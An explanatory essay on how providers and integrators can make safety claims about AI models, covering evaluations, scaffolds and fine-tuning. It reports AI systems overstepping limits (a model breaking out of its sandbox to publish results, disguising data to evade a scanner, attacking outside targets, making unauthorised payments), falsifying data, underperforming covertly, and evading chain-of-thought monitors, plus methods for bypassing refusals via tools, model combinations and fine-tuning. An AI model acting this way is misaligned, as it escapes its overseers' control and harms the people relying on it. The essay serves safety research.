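A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test, though OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was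 given, but took control of the program using a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI then built a version using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

Results like these can't support an inability claim, however carefully it is worded. The provider can, however, give the safeguards' designers a finding that Astra *can* do these things, which is easier to establish because a few genuine successes are enough. Further elicitation can only reveal more capability, so the designers should treat the finding as a minimum and assume that an attacker may get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

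In biology, developers still make inability claims, but narrower ones than before. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) accepts that the model has "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but denies that it has "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. The argument against CB-2 rests largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not overcome several weaknesses that had kept it below CB-2, so Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could not easily replace scarce human experts. This argument is weaker than a measured bound because any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. When Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz agreed but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed it.

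OpenAI does publish numbers for the equivalent boundary. On a test of predicting whether variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. It also stayed on the safe side of the thresholds in three other new tests. OpenAI admits that those three thresholds were hard to set, and it chose them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Results also depend on how refusals are scored. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert level of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting refusals as correct answers raised the score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which is sensible for a claim about ability because a user might find a way around the refusals.

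Some providers try to keep a capability low by leaving it out of training. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker at cyberattacks and biology partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. One advantage of such a claim is that its evidence consists of records, so it does not depend on how the model behaves in tests. But the claim does not show that the model lacks the capability. Astra used general skill to exploit flaws that were disclosed after its training data ended. Leaving out a document also helps little if the retailer gives the model a web search tool that can find it. I expect training claims to be most useful where a task depends on obscure facts that are hard to look up or work out, but even there the provider would still have to run the capability tests.

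### Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

Once a model can do something harmful, the provider has to rely on a claim that it won't. The retailer depends on such a claim whenever its agent could pay a refund that isn't owed. OpenAI tested similar behaviour by giving its models ambiguous instructions in simulated workplaces. It made the tests deliberately difficult, so ordinary use should produce fewer failures. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, against 38.0% for Sol. When the models were also given a policy on when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 4.3% and 7.4%. The contract would have to list that policy as an assumption, since the retailer writes its own instructions and might leave it out.

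A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Testers look for signs of this in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. This gives some reassurance that Astra's lower rate was not due to recognising the test, but it covers only awareness that the models put into words. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it.

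Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know whether Astra would have attacked real ones.

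Attackers create a different problem, because they choose their inputs. In OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in documents and web pages, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. If an attacker could make 1,000 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.9979^{1000} \approx 0.88.$$

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than this. The security firm Gray Swan used a different collection of 1,810 attacks, allowed 15 attempts per scenario, and estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra. Neither figure is wrong, but a retailer that expects hostile text in its order notes needs to know which attacks the provider tried and how many times.

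Even without attackers, rare failures take a great many trials to find. Suppose a model fails at rate $p$ and the provider sees no failures in $n$ independent trials. The chance of that is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes it 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the results support a failure rate below about 0.1%. If the retailer's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, that rate still allows up to about 100 failures a month. To support a rate of one in a million, the provider would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent. If they consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the scenario largely determines what the model does, the provider effectively has closer to 30 trials, which support a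 limit of only about 9.5%.

A test result holds only for inputs like those in the test. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Adding a few sentences to the prompt to explain the harm that false data would cause changed the population of inputs, and Astra then falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. That puts the upper limit on the rate near 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate observed without the explanation. OpenAI similarly warns that a test in which Astra never attacked a planted decoy covered two decoy services during unusually hard exercises, and is limited evidence about anything else.

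### Whether anyone would notice

Fewer observed failures are good news only if the testers would have seen the failures that occurred. METR made this point about Sol. It found Sol's fairly overt misbehaviour reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse, but warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released about ten weeks later, had fewer visible faults and was also harder to monitor.

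OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect Astra's misbehaviour from its chain of thought, compared with previous models. The main cause is that Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. Astra can also control what it writes. In chains of thought of around a thousand tokens, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When told not to think about a trivia question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The UK institute found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve problems that take people under 4 minutes. It cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

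These results also weaken inability claims. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the cases, whereas it caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such covert underperformance reliably. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI has not shown that Astra would do this without being instructed to. Still, a low score on a biology test now needs supporting evidence other than the model's chain of thought. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model on correct answers to see whether its score jumps.

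Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did much better. When OpenAI only told Astra that something was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote less, and some of its attacks on the decoy involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could see everything still caught every attack. Astra also failed to hide long calculations that it could not do without writing them down. A provider could therefore make a useful claim about monitorability if the claim names the monitor, what the monitor can see, the kind of misbehaviour, and whether the model knew about the monitoring.

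The retailer would need to check the second condition especially carefully. Customers may receive only summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in the UK institute's long simulated cyber tasks. If the provider measured its monitor's detection rate on the full reasoning, the retailer cannot assume that its own monitor will match that rate. The retailer would do better to monitor the refunds directly.

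Claims of this kind may also become outdated quickly. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can reuse the same layers for more computation before the model writes anything. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it has not found the cause. The next model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates that release to 17 November, eleven weeks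 after the first Astra.

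## How scaffolding changes what a model-level claim covers

The hypothetical guarantee for Model M assumes that the model runs on its own in version 2.3 of the provider's test software. Almost no customer will run it that way. The retailer puts the model inside its own scaffold, which can change what the model can do and what it refuses to do, even if the weights don't change.

### What a scaffold does to a fixed model

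A model receives a context, which is all the text and images it gets at one time, and produces an output. Training fixes how likely each output is in each context. The scaffold determines which contexts occur, how often the model runs, and what happens to the outputs. Suppose scaffold $S$ produces context $x$ with probability $P_S(x)$, and the model responds harmfully to that context with probability $h(x)$. The share of harmful outputs is then

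$$\sum_x P_S(x)\,h(x).$$

The provider's tests estimate this sum for the provider's own scaffold. The retailer's agent has the same $h$ but a different $P_S$, so its rate may be much higher or lower. A scaffold can change the outcome in several ways:

- It can try again, which helps only if something can recognise the successful attempt.
- It can add memory. A model called afresh knows nothing of the previous call unless the scaffold gives it notes, a summary or its earlier reasoning.
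- It can connect tools. A search engine supplies facts the model never learned, and a payment tool turns a bad answer into a lost sum of money.
- It can split up the task, so that each call sees only a piece. The model may then miss the purpose of the whole.
- It can bring in other models as helpers, with different skills and different habits of refusal.
- It can let in outside text. Web pages, order notes and files enter the context alongside the user's instructions, and the model may follow the wrong ones.

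### One model, two scores

Memory alone can have a very large effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold, the Standard harness, and 99.9% in another, the Provider Adapter harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

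In the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of losing them. Even with its reasoning setting off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already described the mechanism in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores,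 but ARC Prize itself ran the later comparison on Astra.

ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models under identical conditions and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports overlooked this distinction and compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with an official 30.16%, but the two scores may come from different sets of games.

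Gains similar to those on puzzle games also occur on tasks that matter for safety. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an open-weight coding model capture-the-flag exercises and a small computing budget for improving its own performance. They tried more attempts, more rounds of interaction, prompts that the model revised after failing, a better workflow, and further training on the model's own successes. Of these, only further training changes the weights. With less than 36 dollars of computing, they achieved a relative increase of more than 40% in the success rate, from a baseline of 58%. Revising the prompts worked best. This approach suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked. However, a real target may lock the account after a few failures, which rules out most of the retries.

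*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested models on a benchmark for general AI assistants and found that the choice of scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, Anthropic's most capable model in the study gained the most from structured scaffolds, contrary to the study's preregistered prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds.

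An average can also hide part of scaffolding's effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The values range from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on one about reproducing research results, though the lower value is very uncertain. Often a scaffold changes which tasks a model solves without changing how many. Two scaffolds that each solve half the tasks could together solve all of them, so a provider looking for an upper bound should count a task as solved if any scaffold solves it.

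### Refusing in words and refusing in action

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests as chatbots also refuse them as agents. It gave models simulated tools and 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. Many leading models complied with a large number of the tasks even when no one tried to bypass their safeguards. The researchers suggested that safety training might not fully transfer to agents, but testing this directly requires giving a model the same request both as a chatbot and as an agent.

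Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, ran that test on eight open-weight models. They kept the harmful request from AgentHarm fixed and moved from chat to tool use in steps. The refusal rates of three of the models show the pattern:

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
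| Instructions for an agent, but no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, but the model must answer in words | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| Tools visible, and the model must act | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

Telling models that they were agents changed little. Showing them the tools lowered refusal in all eight models, and telling them to use the tools lowered it further. The models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but with tools present, the models refused only when a request registered as considerably more harmful. Chat scores also poorly predicted how far refusal fell. The three models in the table scored within four points of one another in chat, but their scores spanned almost 70 points when acting.

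*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models in six regulated fields, including finance and medicine, and collected 17,420 results. All six models sometimes attempted a forbidden tool call and then declined the request in their final reply. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, and a monitor that read only the replies would have recorded these cases as refusals.

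Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. When they gave five open models tools and a matching request, between 10% and 52% of those refusals turned into unsafe tool calls. The prompts with tools also named the tools, so wording may account for part of the difference. The model at 10% called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate reflects infrequent tool use rather than caution. That low rate could disappear if an integrator got the model to use its tools more often.

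The gap extends to physical actions. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, and 84% when they were told they controlled a robot and had to describe a plan. When they controlled a simulated robot's arms through camera images, they refused 19% of the time. Six of the models then ran a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all the requests made in text but never refused while running the real robot.

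Some of these failures occurred because the models misidentified objects. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised a doll. But Sun and colleagues also ran simulated trials in which they told the models what the objects were. The models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 written plans but in none of the trials where they acted. Each task had only one wording and the groups were small, so the exact rates may not carry over to other robots. The direction of the difference matches what Rodríguez and colleagues found with software tools, where a model can refuse a task in a written plan but carry it out when it has the means.

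### Why an average effect is not enough

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a preregistered study with 60,112 scored evaluations, provides the strongest evidence against a general collapse of safety in scaffolds. Across six models and four benchmarks, safety scores stayed within two percentage points of the bare models' scores under two common scaffolds, one that has a model alternate between reasoning and acting and one that uses several agents. A third scaffold, which splits a question among workers and merges their answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

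Part of that loss came from the measurement. The scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, so the workers answered a different kind of question from the one in the benchmark. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, but not whether a model would carry out a harmful action with a tool, which is where the large drops in refusal appear.

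Even on these milder measures, the average combined opposite effects on different models. With the scaffold that split up questions, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of flattery fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Gringras therefore concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

Scientific agents vary just as much. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both without a scaffold and in each of five published research scaffolds. They sent each request three times and counted it as a failure if any response was harmful. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of direct requests. It failed on 20% and 24% in two of the scaffolds and on 72% in a third, while its rate did not change in a fourth. The newest model, GPT-6 Luna, did no worse on direct requests in any scaffold,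 but attackers who adapted their requests succeeded more often against it in all five. Lee, Sriram and Erichson do not yet know which parts of the scaffolds cause the changes, so an integrator cannot simply remove those parts.

### Safe models in combination

A model-level claim can fail even when the model behaves exactly as its provider promised. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many malicious tasks have a hard part that is innocent and an easy part that is harmful. An adversary can give the hard part to a strong model, which has no reason to refuse it, and the easy part to a weak model with little refusal training. The adversary can then complete the task even though the strong model would refuse to do all of it and the weak model would be unable to.

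In one experiment, Jones and colleagues asked models to write software with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused such requests, and Llama 2 70B usually lacked the skill. Each succeeded less than 4% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Letting each model divide the job and do every part itself barely helped, so the gain came from combining the models. The experiment has weaknesses because a language model wrote the tasks, another judged the results, and some pairs gained little or nothing. But modest judging errors could not explain such a large increase.

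Let $C(M)$ be the set of tasks that a given person can complete with the models in $M$. For models $a$ and $b$, the result means that

$$C(\{a,b\}) \supsetneq C(\{a\}) \cup C(\{b\}).$$

Two providers can each prove that their own model does not enable a task, but these guarantees do not cover using both models together, which may still make the task possible.

A behavioural claim such as "the model never writes malicious code" may remain true while the model contributes to an attack, so it doesn't rule out the risk. An inability claim fails if the testers used the model alone but attackers can combine it with another model. The provider would have to test its model together with the other models an attacker could obtain, and repeat the test when another company releases a new one, since the new model could invalidate the claim. The provider could also never promise that its model contributes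 nothing, because even a model that only explains things well could prepare material for a weaker one, as Jones and colleagues point out.

An integrator can create a similar division by accident. Suppose the retailer uses one model to decide on refunds and another to carry them out. The second model receives "refund order 5512" but not the suspicious conversation that led to it, so its input contains nothing that would prompt a refusal. Testing the second model's refusals on whole conversations would reveal little about how it behaves in this arrangement.

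### Failures that appear only in long tasks

A scaffold can also let a model work for hours or days, which gives it time to find ways around an obstacle. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures of this kind in an internal model built for very long tasks. They occurred during limited internal use, and OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured them.

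In one case, the model was trying to improve the training of a small language model for a public contest. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it offline, then published its results. Earlier models had given up when they reached the sandbox. This model took the wrong goal from outside text and was persistent enough to carry it out.

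In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was sending so the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI now also asks what outcome a whole sequence of actions is working toward.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, and trained the model to retain its instructions over longer runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It gave no detection rate. Because the new tests came from failures OpenAI had already seen, they provide better evidence about known problems than about what a still more persistent model might do.

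A contract should list the length of the run among its assumptions, because a provider that has tested its model only on one-hour tasks has not shown how the model behaves after three days, even with the same tools and instructions.

### Three ways to write the contract

A provider and an integrator could deal with scaffolds in at least three ways. With invented figures, the contracts might read:

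- Strongest scaffold and a margin: "In the strongest scaffold known on 1 October, the model solves fewer than 10% of the tasks in collection C. The danger threshold is 30%."
- Permitted scaffolds: "The model makes unauthorised payments in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, provided that it runs in scaffold A 2.3 or B 1.0 with the listed tools and instructions."
- Re-testing: "The provider supplies a set of tests and the bare model's scores. The integrator runs the tests on its finished agent and relies on its own results."

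The margin is the best choice for claims about dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will not keep to an approved scaffold. It requires skilled staff and a lot of computing, and it produces some false alarms, since a model may cross the lowered threshold without being dangerous. Wei and colleagues advise testers to increase the number of attempts and rounds until the results stop improving, and to show that they have done so. Even then, a new way of revising prompts could raise the score again.

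Nobody has a good method for choosing the size of the margin. The 20-point margin in the example is smaller than the 28-point gap Starace found between scaffolds and the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores. Those gaps partly reflect weak scaffolds, so a provider that starts with a strong one should need a smaller margin. For refusals, there may be no single worst scaffold to test, because the same scaffold can make one model safer and another less safe.

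A provider that lists the permitted scaffolds can make a precise promise about behaviour, but it has to test every combination of their parts. Four sets of tools, three kinds of memory and five sets of instructions make 60 versions. Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 trials per version, or 180,000 in total. The list also has to fix the wording of the instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira found that different instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

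The provider may not be able to tell whether customers keep to the list. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes chatbots whose model, hosting, company data and user settings come from different parties, each of which normally sees only its own part. The problem is worse with an agent that chooses its tools as it works, because part of the system does not exist until the agent runs. A list is therefore most practical where the provider runs the scaffold and the customer can change only a few settings.

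Re-testing checks the agent that customers will use. Lee, Sriram and Erichson recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or the software coordinating them change. They also want testers to keep the bare model as a reference, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a weakness was already in the model or came from the scaffold. The burden of re-testing falls on the integrator. The retailer knows which refunds are owed and can test for wrong ones fairly easily, but it isn't equipped to judge whether an answer about toxic chemicals is dangerous.

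Re-testing also fails when the tests are too short or too few, and OpenAI's experience shows that even a developer testing its own model can miss important failures. A bad result may also be hard to act on. Neumann and Singh argue that the parts of an AI supply chain often blend together, so a test of the whole can show a failure without showing which firm's part caused it.

The provider and the retailer should divide the testing by type of claim. The provider should test for dangerous capabilities with the strongest scaffolds and helper models it can assemble, and the retailer should test how the finished agent handles refunds. The provider should also supply the bare model's results on the refund tests, so that the retailer can tell whether its scaffold worsened performance. Neither firm's tests would cover a customer who collects harmless answers from the refund agent and uses another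 model to finish a harmful task.

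## Fine-tuning and customization as breaches of the model-level claim

Unlike adding a scaffold, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Once the retailer has trained its rented model on old support chats, its agent runs on a model that the provider has never tested. Even one more training step produces a file that no longer matches the fingerprint in Model M's guarantee. The provider and the retailer then have to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

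### Why safe behaviour is easy to train away

A model acquires most of its knowledge and skill in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it on far less data to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This later training mostly leaves the earlier capabilities in place, and a little more training can undo its effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around the underlying capabilities.

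Nothing in the retailer's training protects the refusals. Let $\theta$ be the provider's weights, and let each past chat $i$ consist of standing instructions $s_i$, a customer's message $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the model should imitate. Fine-tuning looks for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that makes those answers most likely:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

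Every term in the sum comes from a chat in the retailer's records. If no customer ever asked for help with a weapon, the sum contains no penalty for ceasing to refuse such requests. Nearly every example also rewards giving the customer an answer, which may push the model towards answering everything.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much damage ordinary training could do. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose in every case:

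| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, that means 105 harmful answers instead of 18. Safety consistently fell more in some categories, including fraud, so an average over all 11 could understate the problem for a shop that mainly worries about fraud. Deliberate attacks did far more harm. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

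Both models are obsolete, but researchers are still studying the weakness. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that training on carefully chosen examples from a harmless collection easily compromises a model's safety training. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when a model trained on harmless answers to requests it used to refuse also starts to comply with harmful requests. A retailer might well train on such answers, since they are the obvious remedy if its agent refuses to discuss the return of a kitchen knife.

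### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause harm unrelated to refusals. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that GPT-4o, after training to write insecure code without telling the user, also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. Emergent misalignment is the paper's term for this effect, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones.

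*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, describes fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no comment on it. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. About 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The figure was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

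Training on secure code in the same format did not cause the problem, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the examples matters, and not only the code.

These models typically still refused openly harmful requests. This is the most awkward finding for a safety case, because a retailer that repeated only Qi and colleagues' test could have passed them as safe. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour, so the two failures need separate tests.

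The effect's apparent size depends on how testers measure it. The 20% falls to 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). But asking for answers as Python code, which resembled the training data, raised the rate, even in some models that had seemed unaffected. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate also changes when different judges score the same answers, and that a single rate does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a harmless counterpart.

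The effect also appears in open models from other companies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an erosion of alignment from earlier training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points to a persona-like pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Removing this pattern throughout the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the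 original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

So far this result comes from a single model, but if it holds for others, a provider could suppress the pattern whenever a customer fine-tunes. Simpler precautions look less promising. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping the training early would help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. But they could partly predict a model's answers after fine-tuning from its internal activity on the same questions beforehand, which might eventually help testers decide where to look.

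These rates all come from models less capable than Astra. GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o, which did worse than smaller models, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models are immune.

### Other ways to customize a model

The retailer could adapt its model by other methods. Ranked from the least to the most disturbance of the provider's evidence, they are:

| Customization | What changes | What remains of the evidence |
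|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The text the model receives | Most capability results; behaviour needs a check with the new wording |
| Retrieved documents | The text, including new facts and possibly hostile instructions | The same, except for claims that the model lacks knowledge the documents contain |
| Compression (storing the weights less precisely) | Most weights, slightly, usually with no new training goal | A good guide, but every measured rate needs a spot check |
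| Adapter (a small set of added weights) | Behaviour, much as in full fine-tuning | As after full fine-tuning, until someone removes the adapter |
| Merging (combining the weights of several models) | Potentially every weight, by a large amount | Results for each ingredient, but none for the mixture |
| Distillation (training one model to imitate another) | The model itself | Results for a different model |

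Compression and merging are ranked here by how the methods work, and measurements could change the order. Adapters deserve more suspicion than their size suggests, because Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which a single adapter of the smallest kind was enough to cause emergent misalignment. But the retailer can remove an adapter and get back exactly the model that the provider tested.

Distillation can pass on a flaw that isn't visible in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used a version of GPT-4.1 that was misaligned after training on insecure code to generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The copy gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as copies trained on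 numbers from well-behaved models. Training on the misaligned model's correct worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, with about 8% misaligned answers compared with less than 1% for the control models.

In their tests with language models, traits passed only between models with the same or a closely matching starting point. Cloud and colleagues prove part of the reason. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small training step $\Delta\theta_T$ gave the teacher its trait. If the student then takes a small step $\Delta\theta_S$ towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any subject at all,

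$$\langle \Delta\theta_S, \Delta\theta_T \rangle \ge 0.$$

The student's weights thus move either partly in the direction of the teacher's change or at right angles to it. Putting the teacher's data into the model's context instead did not transmit any trait. That test covered only harmless preferences for certain animals and trees, but it supports placing retrieved text well below training in the ranking.

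The retailer should therefore find out who wrote its old chats. If an earlier chatbot built on the same model wrote half of them, the retailer would be distilling that chatbot into its new agent without meaning to.

### Voiding the claim

The simplest contract term ends the provider's guarantees as soon as anyone changes the weights. This keeps the provider from making guarantees about a new model for which it has no direct evidence. But it also means the retailer can't rely on evidence that still applies, such as the records of the original training data. And whatever the law says about firms that modify models, the retailer isn't equipped to argue that the new model is safe with respect to weapons and cyberattacks, as this term would require.

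The term achieves even less for open-weight models, because someone who intends harm loses nothing when the guarantee lapses. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the provider's filters and train away its refusals, and the provider cannot recall the copies.

### Fine-tuning under the provider's control

A provider that keeps its weights private can guarantee more, because customers upload their data and the provider does the training. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests screening the data and comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. The contract could then guarantee that the fine-tuned model has passed a named set of tests, if the customer trains only through this service. The provider can also keep its filters running around the new model.

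Screening training data is the weaker precaution. Qi and colleagues' openly harmful examples passed the checks that OpenAI applied at the time. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught all 100 of those they tested, but neither it nor the other screening tools flagged a subtler set of ten. Fine-tuning on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from zero to 87.3%. Screening also misses harmless data that does damage by accident, and it requires the retailer to show its customers' chats to the provider.

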